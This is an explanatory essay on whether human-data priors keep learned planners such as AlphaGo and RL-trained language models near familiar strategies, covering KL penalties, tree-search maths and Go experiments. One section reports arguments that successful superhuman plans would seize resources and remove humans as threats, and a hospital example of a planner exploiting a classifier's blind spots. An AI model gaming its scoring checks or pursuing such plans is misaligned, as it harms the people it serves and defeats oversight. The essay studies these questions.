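# Do human-data priors keep learned planners near familiar strategies?

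## What does it mean for an AI planner to stay near familiar strategies?

Many AI systems start as a network trained to predict the moves in human games, the next word in human writing or the motions in human demonstrations. Developers then improve the network by letting it search ahead, play against itself or practise on problems that a computer can score. The result is a learned planner, a system that chooses actions by search or extended reasoning, guided by a trained network.

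Researchers disagree about how much human data still influences a planner after later training. Some expect the planner's solutions to stay near familiar strategies, meaning strategies that people in the field already use or would have a fair probability of using. Others expect the solutions to become less familiar as training selects more strongly for success. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three separate claims as one: that human data shapes what a system tries first, that it limits what the system finally chooses, and that it makes the choice safe, or at least understandable to people. A system can try human-looking options first and still settle on something else, and a familiar strategy can still be dangerous, as many frauds are.

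### One move in a chess game

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action (or, for a language model, each possible text) a probability in a given situation. In the middle of a game, for example, a chess program's policy might give 50% to a bishop move, 30% to a knight move, 19.9% to castling, 0.1% to pushing a pawn near the program's own king, and zero to the other legal moves. These probabilities are the program's prior if it has them before it looks ahead or receives any reward.

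Such numbers often come from imitation learning, in which developers train the network on a large collection of positions from human games to predict what the players did. The result is a human-data prior, so the 0.1% means that roughly one player in a thousand would push the pawn here.

Next the program searches, trying moves, replies and answers to those replies, and estimating where each line leads. It cannot follow most lines to the end of the game, so it relies on a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given situation. If the value function puts the program's winning chances at 55% after the bishop move and 70% after the pawn push, search can lead it to choose the push even though the prior favours the bishop move. But the program has to examine the push long enough to find that out, and programs of this kind usually spend more effort on the moves their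 prior favours.

Unlike search, reinforcement learning (RL) changes the network, raising the probability of actions that earned reward. In self-play, a form of RL, the program learns from games against itself. If the pawn push keeps winning, training may raise its probability from 0.1% to 60%, and the next search starts from 60%. In this way, a prior that first summarized human habits can come to summarize the program's own experience, without anyone deleting human data.

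A language model can also play chess, because its training text includes game records and it can continue a record with a plausible next move. A language model trained only to predict text, before any RL, is called a base model. It amounts to a human-data prior over anything people write down, including chess games, proofs, computer programs and business plans.

### Where human data gets in

In the chess example, human data supplied the proposals, but it can also supply the judgement of outcomes. A developer might train the value function on the results of human games, or ask grandmasters to grade the program's moves. Either way, a strategy that people misjudge can get a poor score even if it would have won.

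This second possibility worries David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go and chess programs, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards based on human "prejudgement", where an expert grades an action without seeing its consequences. They argue that such rewards usually cap performance because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater underrates. They want "grounded" rewards that come from the environment, such as exam results for a tutoring system or measured tensile strength for a system that designs materials. Chess has a grounded reward because its rules determine who won.

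Designers can also use human data through an explicit penalty. They keep a fixed reference policy, often the base model, and penalize the system for departing from it during training or search. The system may then find a strange move, rate it highly and still reject it because the penalty is larger than the gain.

A planner can have any mixture of these. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians. Its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, by Silver and Sutton's account. Its early proposals therefore drew on human work, but the software that checked them accepts any valid proof, however odd. Silver and Sutton present AlphaProof as an example of getting past human data. If they are right, the ceiling they describe cannot come from a human starting point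 alone and must come from a human judge or from stopping at imitation.

### What a departure costs

The usual measure for such a penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which gives the distance of one probability distribution from another. For a planner's policy π and a reference policy p, it is

D(π ‖ p) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / p(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a, and actions that π never takes add nothing. The result is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

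If the planner commits to a single action, π(a) is 1 for that action, only one term of the sum remains, and the divergence is ln(1/p(a)). Always playing the bishop move, which had probability one half, gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. Always playing the pawn push, which had probability 1 in 1,000, gives ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The divergence is about ten times as large for a move that was five hundred times less likely, so it rises slowly as moves become less familiar. An action with a reference probability of exactly zero would give an infinite divergence, but neural networks normally assign every option at least a tiny probability.

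A KL penalty multiplies this divergence by a strength β and subtracts it from the expected reward. The policy that maximizes the result gives each action a probability proportional to p(a) · exp(r(a)/β), where r(a) is the action's reward. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the reward serves as evidence about what to do and the penalty keeps the updated policy from straying too far from the prior.

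By the same formula, the pawn push becomes as likely as the bishop move only if its reward is higher by β · ln 500, or about 6.2β. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, then at β = 0.1 the push needs a winning chance 62 percentage points higher than the bishop move's, an advantage that almost no move has in a normal position. At β = 0.01, it needs about six points. The designers' choice of β therefore determines whether the same human data constrains a planner strongly or hardly at all.

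### Four ways to measure familiarity

Chess researchers often report move-match accuracy, the share of positions in which a program picks the same move as the human player. A finer measure is the probability that a model of human play assigns to the program's move. KL divergence compares whole policies. Researchers can also ask experts whether they would consider a given move or plan.

These do not always agree, even in the toy position. The following comparison of four programs assumes that human players there actually split 50, 30, 19.9 and 0.1 percent.

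| Program | Expected match with the human's move | KL divergence from human play |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes its moves in the human proportions | 38% | 0 nats |
| Always plays the bishop move | 50% | 0.7 nats |
| Always plays the knight move | 30% | 1.2 nats |
| Always pushes the pawn | 0.1% | 6.9 nats |

A perfect imitator has a divergence of zero, but it matches people's moves less often than a program that always plays the most common move, because even two players with the same habits often choose differently. Match accuracy also treats all mismatches the same. If the human played the bishop move, a knight move and the pawn push both count as failures, though one is ordinary and the other is very rare. Their probabilities under a human model show this difference.

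Figures for a whole game can also hide a single important move. Suppose a game has forty moves, all with the same spread of human choices, and a program plays the most common human move 39 times and a one-in-a-thousand move once. Compared with playing the most common move every time, its expected match rate falls from 50% to just under 49%, and its total divergence rises from about 28 nats to 34. Most of that divergence still comes from the 39 common moves. Yet the rare move may have decided the game, so neither figure is much help in judging whether a planner does unfamiliar things *when it matters*.

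Probabilities of whole plans mislead in the opposite direction, by making nearly every long plan look unusual, even a conventional one. For example, forty moves with a probability of 50% each have a joint probability of about one in a trillion. Experts can judge familiarity better because they recognise the ideas behind moves. A grandmaster may see a standard sacrifice in a move to which a model of club players gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, and may be unable to say what ten individually ordinary moves are for. But expert judgement is prone to hindsight, because people find reasons for a move once it has won. All these measures also depend on which humans are used for comparison, such as club players or world champions.

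### The case that success selects for strangeness

The best-known argument against relying on human-like plans comes from people who think advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Rob Bensinger laid it out in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). The institute is a nonprofit that has long warned about AI risk, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Bensinger considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans one could write down, with weights that depend on length. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as building a fast-running emulation of a human brain. He claims that executing it would very probably kill everyone, because a task that hard requires capabilities that are dangerous in themselves. He also argues that a plan is more likely to succeed if it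 includes steps that gather resources and remove potential threats, and that humans are both a resource and a potential threat.

Bensinger thinks the danger comes from the plans that work, whatever kind of mind produces them. People miss this because the impressive plans they know all came from other people, who share values, ways of thinking and limits. He then says that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He extends this to systems that learn by imitation: "You don't need to be a human in order to model humans". A weather model, for example, does not resemble a cloud. In a footnote he concedes that neither picture is a very good approximation of a machine-learning system. His narrower point there is that we trust plans because they are weak or because humans wrote them, and that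 neither condition will last.

The argument is about danger, but it contains a claim about familiarity that Bayes' rule makes explicit. The chance that a successful plan is of a certain kind is proportional to how often the planner proposes that kind, times how often that kind succeeds. Suppose 99.9% of a planner's proposals are conventional and 0.1% are strange. On a routine task, where conventional plans work half the time and strange ones 60% of the time, about one success in 800 is strange. With the same prior on a very hard task, where conventional plans work once in a million tries and strange ones once in a hundred, strange plans make up 91% of the successes. These figures are invented, and much of the dispute is about the assumption behind the hard-task result, that some strange proposals do far better than anything conventional.

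Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designs modelled on the brain, reaches a similar forecast for different reasons. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that in practice an AI can do impressive things in only two ways. It can imitate skilled humans, which he thinks explains nearly all the ability of today's language models and also their lack of ruthlessness. Or it can search for actions that bring about a desired outcome, by any means available. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to need this kind of search, whether developers add it to language models or build something new.

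One commenter under the essay objected that RL makes up a growing share of language-model training, and that a system built on human imitation might pursue outcomes and still keep human-like goals. In the same discussion, Byrnes proposed imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make real scientific progress, they would need some mechanism for deciding which new ideas to keep. He argued that this mechanism would have to select for results, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries.

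Silver and Sutton share much of this forecast and welcome it. They expect exploration methods that find behaviour "radically different from human priors", and they point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, which they say "discovered fundamentally new strategies for chess and Go". To illustrate the ceiling on learning from human data, they describe an agent trained on human thought and expert answers 5,000 years ago. It might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and it could have got beyond that only by testing its ideas against the world.

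### The case that human-like proposals persist

Pope answered an early version of Bensinger's argument on Twitter, and Bensinger copied the answer into the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Pope first objected that stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step during training, is nothing like drawing at random from all the networks that would perform well. He also argued that Bensinger's observation about people is evidence against the idea that layered search processes yield random-looking plans, because such processes produced human brains, and human plans do not look like random samples.

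In a follow-up he added that one can describe any process of training or planning as random sampling from some prior, so the description is uninformative until someone specifies the prior and how it differs from the one that human learning produces. This seems logically right, and it applies to both camps, because "human-like" is no more exact than "random" until someone names a reference distribution. One participant suggested specifying that human plans come from a distribution with special biological and cultural features that artificial networks will lack. Another found Pope's reply too narrow because it dealt with the networks that training directly produces and neglected the larger systems that people might assemble from them, which include learned planners.

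Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that few data sources can train a powerful AI in the near future, and that most of them are human text. He thinks this makes the resulting systems more similar to people than the similarity between human and AI learning methods would suggest. He considers a challenge from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, to get an AI to duplicate a strawberry down to the cellular level without wrecking the world as a side effect. Nobody has examples of people doing that, so Pope would train the AI on broader activities that have many examples, such as following instructions and doing scientific research, and then chain together many research steps under human supervision. Each step would be of a kind people know, even though no person has ever made the final product.

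Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, takes a middle position. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) responds to Yudkowsky's doubt that imitating human thoughts could produce a powerful system, since too much human thinking is hidden. Christiano found this doubt plausible but far from obvious, and gave roughly 50-50 odds that imitating human thought would be economically competitive at the time of transformative AI. He also thought AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting humans, and might do science in a way people would recognise even if their minds were quite different. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that a system trained on examples of someone trying to be nice is more likely to end up modelling the process that produced the examples than to learn a general habit of niceness.

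Belrose and Pope come closest to describing an actual planner. They imagine a hospital system that asks a large language model (LLM) for N possible operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They argue that the classifier works "more like a Bayesian update on the LLM's prior over operation plans" than like the system's true goal. Even if N is enormous, they expect plans that exploit the classifier's blind spots, such as an instruction to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than cunning schemes such as blackmailing the administrators.

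This example is less reassuring than its place in Belrose and Pope's essay suggests. A plan for a hospital to clean and never operate is harmless compared with blackmail, but no surgeon would propose it. Belrose and Pope are thus predicting that hard selection on a flawed score will produce unfamiliar strategies, though silly ones. The outcome also depends heavily on N, the number of proposals the planner draws. If a strategy has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a planner that draws ten proposals has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With a thousand proposals the chance is 63%, and with five thousand it is over 99%. A planner that draws ten proposals is therefore close to a human-like planner whatever its score rewards, but with five thousand its behavior depends on the score.

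### What each side should expect to see

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the pessimists offer too little that anyone could check. They say that the recent book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. The optimists' essays also contain few numbers about planners. Still, the two positions imply different things about existing systems.

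If human-like proposals keep a planner near familiar strategies, a chess or Go program that starts from human games should still play differently from a self-taught one after long training. Its moves should keep a fair probability under a model of human play, and extra search should mostly change which familiar move it picks. In language models, RL should mainly make the system more reliable at producing answers that the base model would sometimes have given. If selection for success outweighs this effect, the human-trained and self-taught programs should move toward the same play and away from human habits, fastest in the positions that people handle worst. A language model with enough RL should solve problems that its base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts.

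Neither set of results would settle whether the planner is safe or understandable. In a comment under *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose*, Belrose denied that the case for controllable AI depends on future systems resembling language models, and said it depends on developers being able to optimise a system's internals directly. Silver and Sutton, who want AI to move beyond human data, accept that this may make AI harder to interpret. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gave the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People must either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large space of things the AI could do.

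Resemblance alone is also weak evidence that a prior caused it. Suppose a program castles early, as people do. It may have learned this from human games, or castling early may be good chess, in which case a program trained without human games would do it too. To tell these explanations apart, one has to compare programs that differ in their human data and in as little else as possible.

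## How does a learned prior decide which options a search considers?

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo searched with a prior learned from human games, yet in the second game it played a move that the prior gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, explains why such a program usually examines human-looking moves and how it can still play something else.

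In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Sarah Dean (2026) writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that a player has around 250 choices per turn and a game lasts around 150 moves, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. A program can examine only a tiny fraction of them, so which ones it examines first matters a lot.

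### Four steps in each simulation

The search builds a tree that starts from the current position and branches with each possible move. It grows the tree through thousands of short passes called simulations, each with four steps.

The first step is selection. The program starts from the current position and picks the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it leaves the part of the tree it has built. In the expansion step, it adds the new position to the tree, runs the policy network on it once and stores a prior probability for every legal move. (AlphaGo added a position only after about forty visits, so that the slow policy network could keep up.) In the evaluation step, the program estimates who will win from the new position. AlphaGo averaged two estimates, one from its value function and one from a quick game that a fast, crude policy played to the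 end. In the final step, backup, the program adds one visit to every move on the path and sets each move's value to the average of all the evaluations made beneath it.

When time runs out, the program plays the move the search visited most. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, preferred this to the move with the highest average value because a few outlying evaluations can distort an average.

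The prior enters through the score in the selection step. For each move a, the score is

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the move's average value so far, P(a) its prior probability, n(a) the number of visits it has had, and N the number of visits to all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the second term counts, and AlphaGo used c = 5. That term is a bonus for moves that the prior favours and the search has so far neglected. It falls when the program visits the move and rises slowly when it visits others.

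Google Research's *AlphaGo* described the policy network as narrowing the search to "only the moves most likely to lead to a win". This description is slightly too strong, because the network that supplied AlphaGo's prior predicted which moves people would play, and the search's selection rule never excludes a legal move with a positive prior. The search just takes longer to try moves with low priors.

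### A familiar move and an unfamiliar one

The delay caused by a low prior is easy to calculate for a position with just two moves. Suppose move A has a prior of 0.9999, move B has a prior of 0.0001, and the search starts with equal values for both, so that only the bonus separates them. After N simulations, all spent on A, the bonus for A is c · 0.9999 · √N / (1 + N) and the bonus for B is c · 0.0001 · √N. The factors c and √N cancel, so B has the larger bonus once 1 + N exceeds 9,999. The search therefore first tries B after about 10,000 simulations, whatever c is. More generally, when values are equal, a move with prior p gets its first visit after roughly 1/p simulations.

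Suppose the search now finds that B's value is 0.1 higher than A's. AlphaGo scored a loss as −1 and a win as +1, so this difference equals five percentage points in winning chances. With c at 5, the bonus for A has by then shrunk to 0.05, and the next 10,000 simulations all go to B. After about 20,000 simulations in total, B has more visits than A, and the program plays it. A program that stopped at 15,000 would still play A, even though it had estimated a higher value for B. Silver and colleagues guarded against this by making AlphaGo search for longer whenever the most visited move was not the highest-valued one.

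The assumption of equal starting values matters a lot. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a later version, AlphaGo Zero, in which every untried move starts with a value of 0, halfway between a loss and a win. With this default, a program that is losing tries strange moves much sooner than one that is comfortably ahead. With c at 5, if the program is ahead and A has a value of 0.5, the search needs about a million simulations to reach B. If the program is losing and A has a value of −0.5, the search tries B after about a hundred.

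Delays also multiply when a plan needs several unlikely moves. Suppose B is good only if the program follows it, after an obvious reply, with another move whose prior is 0.0001. Until the search tries the follow-up, B looks no better than A and gets about one visit in 10,000. The search needs about 10,000 visits to the position after B to try the follow-up, which takes around a hundred million simulations in total. A prior that hardly matters for one unlikely move can therefore keep the search from finding a plan that needs several, unless an intermediate position already looks promising.

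In open-ended tasks, a learned prior can exclude an option entirely instead of only delaying it. A program that writes text or proofs cannot list every possible next step, so it usually draws a short list of candidates from its policy, as the hospital planner described earlier does. If an unlikely option is not on that list, searching the list for longer will not find it.

### When the evaluation repeats the human mistake

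So far B has looked good as soon as the program tried it. But suppose the value function learned from human judgements and people underrate B, so its first evaluation comes out 0.1 below A's. With c at 5, the search does not return to B until it has run about 200,000 simulations, so a shorter search evaluates B only once.

More simulations can help, because each further visit reaches another position beyond B, which the value function may score more accurately than it first scored B. But if it undervalues the whole type of position that B leads to, the extra visits only add more mistakenly low scores to the average. A larger c would bring the search back to B sooner but wouldn't correct the scores.

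In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), David Silver said that the chess engine Stockfish relied on a module that judged positions by human standards. In one game, AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and tried to give up a fifth. Stockfish rated its own position as overwhelmingly good, while AlphaZero's evaluation favoured AlphaZero. Silver thought the human standards made it hard for Stockfish to "break away" and understand a fundamentally different position. This anecdote comes from the developer of the rival program, but it is useful because Stockfish at that time had no learned policy to guide its search. It also searched far more positions than AlphaZero did, so a narrow human prior over moves cannot explain the error.

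### Search as a penalised choice

The selection rule began as a handmade heuristic. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a problem of the kind met earlier in the discussion of KL penalties. Let y(a) be the share of visits that the search gives to move a. Each simulation goes to the move where a small increase in visits would most improve

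Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(P ‖ y), with λ = c · √N / (k + N),

where k is the number of legal moves. The search therefore comes close to maximising expected value minus a KL penalty for departing from the prior. Since λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, a hundred times as many simulations cut the penalty to about a tenth.

The table applies this to moves A and B, with c = 5 and B's value 0.1 higher than A's. It shows the optimal share of visits for B under the penalty.

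| Simulations | Penalty strength λ | Best share for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 95% |

B's share stays close to its prior until λ falls below B's advantage of 0.1, at 2,500 simulations, and then rises quickly. In a long enough search, a modest difference in value outweighs a prior of 9,999 to 1.

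But the table assumes B's value is known, and an actual search has to visit B to learn it. Between 2,500 and 10,000 simulations, the best share of visits for B grows, but the search gives it none. The actual share catches up with the best share only at about 40,000 simulations, when both are near 75%. So besides acting as a penalty, the prior controls what evidence the search collects.

Grill and colleagues recognized this lag, noting that the search needs many simulations before it samples some actions even once, and that visit counts can be slow to reflect a promising discovery. They built a variant that computes the best shares directly from the estimated values and compared it with MuZero, a relative of AlphaGo that learns a model of its environment instead of being given the rules. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the variant did much better with five simulations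 per move, but the two reached similar scores from about 24 simulations onwards. Relying on visit counts therefore did the most harm when the program had fewer simulations than options.

The penalty in this formula also reverses the order of the one introduced earlier, putting the prior first and the new policy second. This changes what counts as a large departure. Suppose a policy moves 99% of its probability to B. The earlier penalty, D(y ‖ P), is about 9.1 nats if B's prior was 1 in 10,000 and 13.6 nats if it was 1 in a million. The search's penalty, D(P ‖ y), is 4.6 nats in both cases. It mainly penalizes moving probability away from moves that had high prior probability, and the prior probability of the replacement makes almost no difference. A move with a very low prior takes the search longer to find than one with a moderately low prior, but is about as easy to adopt once found.

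Designers can increase the prior's influence on the search by raising c. With a very large c, the search roughly reproduces the prior, while with a c close to zero, it follows its value estimates (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*).

### Where AlphaGo got its proposals and its judgement

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's prior, a neural network, to predict human moves in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server. It predicted the human move correctly in 57% of positions it had not seen. They then trained a copy further with reinforcement learning by having it play against its own earlier versions. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original when neither used search.

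AlphaGo played better when its search prior came from a policy trained to imitate humans than when it came from the stronger policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Silver and colleagues suggested that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. They did not present this as a tested result, but the selection rule makes it plausible. If a policy gives 99.9% of its probability to one move, the search needs about a thousand simulations to try even the best alternative, compared with about five if a more human policy gives that alternative 20%. The human data probably widened the search in this comparison, although people usually fear that it will do the opposite.

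AlphaGo's strength depended heavily on the quality of its prior. When Silver and colleagues replaced the policy network's probabilities with those of a much cruder policy based on local patterns of stones, the program's Elo rating dropped from 2,890 to 2,077. At that gap, the stronger player wins about 99 games in 100.

The opposite was true of the value function, which worked better when based on games played by the RL policy than when based on the human imitator. The team had also tried training directly on the outcomes of human games, but the network memorised them. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Training instead on 30 million positions from separate self-play games brought both errors to about 0.23.

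In each of these games, the human imitator played the opening moves, the program made one random legal move, and the RL policy then played both sides to the end. The training example was the position just after the random move. The value function was therefore trained on millions of positions that followed moves a sensible player would rarely choose, which seems like good preparation for judging an unfamiliar move on its merits.

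Human games still influenced how AlphaGo evaluated positions. The RL policy started as a copy of the policy trained to imitate human players, and the fast policy that played out quick games was trained on another eight million positions from human games. But the rules decided who won each quick game, so human habits could bias the estimate without changing what counted as a win.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played its best-known move, the 37th of the second game, against Lee Sedol in Seoul. According to Dean, commentators almost unanimously said that no human would play it. Lee took more than twelve minutes to answer and lost the game. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. Silver told MIT Technology Review that the move had surprised AlphaGo's makers too.

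After the match, Google reported that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Dean explains that this figure came from the imitation policy, the same network that proposed moves to the search. The planner therefore chose a move that its human-data prior rated as very unlikely.

The search could settle on such a move only if the move's average value was higher than that of the more familiar alternatives. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers that the value must have been very high to overcome such a low probability. Grill and colleagues' result suggests that a small advantage could have been enough. An unlikely move receives half the visits once its advantage is twice λ. With c at 5 and a million simulations, that is 0.01, or half a percentage point in winning chances.

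AlphaGo could run many simulations quickly. The version that played the European champion Fan Hui five months before the Lee match could use 1,202 processors, and each processor thread could play out about a thousand quick games per second from an empty board. At anything near that rate, 10,000 simulations take well under a second. It is uncertain exactly how long the search took to consider move 37, partly because the earlier version rescaled its prior probabilities and the one that faced Lee may have done the same. Still, a machine of this size could consider a single move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 without much difficulty.

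Getting a high evaluation was probably harder for the move than being proposed. If AlphaGo's value function had rated the move as low as the commentators first did, the search would have tried it and dropped it. But the developers had trained the Lee Sedol version's value function on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, using search, and had repeated the process several times. By then its evaluations had moved some way from human opinion, while the proposals were still learned from human games.

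The 1 in 10,000 probability given for move 37 is an imperfect measure of how strange the move was. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game. The imitation policy had learned from strong players on an online server, and Lee was far better than most of them. Low probabilities also add up. If fifty legal moves in a position each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a person will play one of them about once in every 200 such positions. People do make moves this rare, often as mistakes. Move 37 stood out because a search chose it over the familiar moves and it turned out well.

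### Feeding the search back into the prior

Finding move 37 did not change AlphaGo's human prior. In the same position, the policy network would have assigned the move the same tiny probability, and the search would have had to find it again. Later programs in the family, beginning with AlphaGo Zero, train the policy network to match the share of visits the search gives each move, so a successful rare move gains probability, as the pawn push did in the earlier chess example.

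Grill and colleagues point out that a move can gain from this kind of training only if the search has tried it at least once. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, too few to reach a move with a prior of 0.0001 when values are equal. Its developers therefore mixed random noise into the prior for the current position, with a weight of 25%. If the noise happens to give B a probability of 10%, B's prior rises to about 2.5% and the search tries it after about 40 simulations. The search can still reject B, but only after evaluating it, and over millions of training games it tries almost every move in this way.

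## Do game programs that start from human games end up playing differently?

AlphaGo Zero's network started from random weights in 2017, so it had no habits learned from human games. It beat related DeepMind programs that had learned from human games, but each of them also differed from it in other ways. Its wins therefore don't prove that human data limits a program, though people often cite them as proof.

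### An imitator and a self-taught player

Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. At first it was well ahead of AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) estimates from the learning curves that AlphaGo Zero overtook it after about 20 hours. The network trained on human games levelled off at an Elo rating of about 3,500 and ended some 500 points behind.

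The imitator still predicted human moves better. On a separate set of professional games, its top choice matched the human move in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The two percentages are weak evidence for that, because they are consistent with the networks disagreeing in anywhere from 5.3% to almost 97% of positions.

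The 49% is the more surprising number, because AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game. A program choosing at random among 250 legal moves would match the professional less than 1% of the time. Training only to win was enough to find about half of the moves that professionals play, so human data need not be the reason a human-started program plays those moves. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, matched professionals slightly more often, at 51.3%. This gives no sign that longer self-play steadily reduces the overall match, though the difference in network size may also have affected the result.

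AlphaGo Zero was also better at judging who would win a professional game. Its error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the imitator, where always guessing 50% would score 0.25. These figures come from the paper's table; in the paper's text, the ranking is reversed. The training method may explain part of the gap, because the team gave outcome prediction only a hundredth of its normal weight to stop the imitator from memorising results.

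This experiment compares imitation alone with self-play alone. The imitator had no self-play training, so its plateau is not evidence about a program that starts from human games and then trains against itself.

### AlphaGo Master

DeepMind's AlphaGo Master also learned from human games first and then from self-play. It used the same learning algorithm, network architecture and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. In January 2017, Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. In DeepMind's internal tournament, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, Master 4,858, and AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, 3,739. AlphaGo Zero also won a 100-game match against Master 89–11.

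Judging by the ratings, doing without human games seems to have been a minor part of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, but Master, which had started from human games, was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. Demis Hassabis and David Silver, in a blog post quoted in Scientific American's *AI versus AI*, wrote that the new technique was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

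Network design can explain much of that rise. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's plain layers to residual ones, which pass their input forward along with their output, added over 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero also looked ahead during practice games. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said in Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input* that this let it train faster and become a better player in the end. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee reflects all these changes.

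That leaves 327 points between Master and AlphaGo Zero, and the starting point may not explain those either. Master used handcrafted features to describe the position, and it still played out quick games to help evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero took only the stones as input and played out no quick games. The version of AlphaGo Zero that won the match had also trained for 40 days on 29 million games, and Silver and colleagues give no matching figures for Master.

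The ratings also don't measure how familiar either program's play was. Silver and colleagues did not report how often Master's network predicted professional moves. These results don't rule out that Master played more like AlphaGo Zero than like a person.

### Corner sequences and ladders

AlphaGo Zero's practice games are better evidence of how closely a program's play resembles human play. Go games usually begin in the corners, where players have worked out standard sequences called joseki. Silver and colleagues tracked when five joseki from professional play first appeared in training, and which corner sequences the program favoured at each stage. After 10 hours it preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often played a 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone deep inside a corner that the opponent has started to claim. Professionals often play this joseki too, but AlphaGo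 Zero found it without human help. It later replaced the joseki with a variation that was new to professionals.

In other respects, AlphaGo Zero learned in a very different order from people. After three hours it chased captures greedily, as beginners do, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive, but it understood ladders only much later. In a ladder, the attacker keeps threatening to capture a group on the next move, and the defender keeps adding a stone to escape. The chase zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge or a stone that saves the defender. Ladders are among the first things people learn about Go, and Silver and colleagues found the delay surprising. It may have happened because a person can see the pattern once and extend it in their head, while the network had to learn that a stone on the far side of the board decides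 a fight dozens of moves later. Human games reflect players' knowledge of ladders, so a network that started from those games would probably pick up some of that knowledge earlier.

### When a starting point should fade

A simple model helps to explain why a human start might disappear from some of a program's choices and remain in others. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of every move by exp(η · Q), where Q is the move's value and η is a learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After T rounds, the log odds of an unfamiliar move B against a familiar move A are

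ln( p(B) / p(A) ) + T · η · ( Q(B) − Q(A) ).

The first term comes from the human data and never changes, while the second grows as training continues. If move A starts with probability 0.9999 and move B with 0.0001, the first term is −9.2. With η at 0.1 and B better by 0.1, B catches up after about 920 rounds and reaches 99% after about 1,400. If B is better by only 0.01, both take ten times as long. If the moves are equally good, the odds stay at 9,999 to 1.

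In this model, human habits fade if they lose games but persist if they don't affect the result. The model assumes that training has an accurate value for each move, which requires the program to try both, and that nothing pulls the policy back towards human play. With a KL penalty towards the human policy, as in the earlier chess example, a familiar move can remain more likely than a slightly better one however long training lasts.

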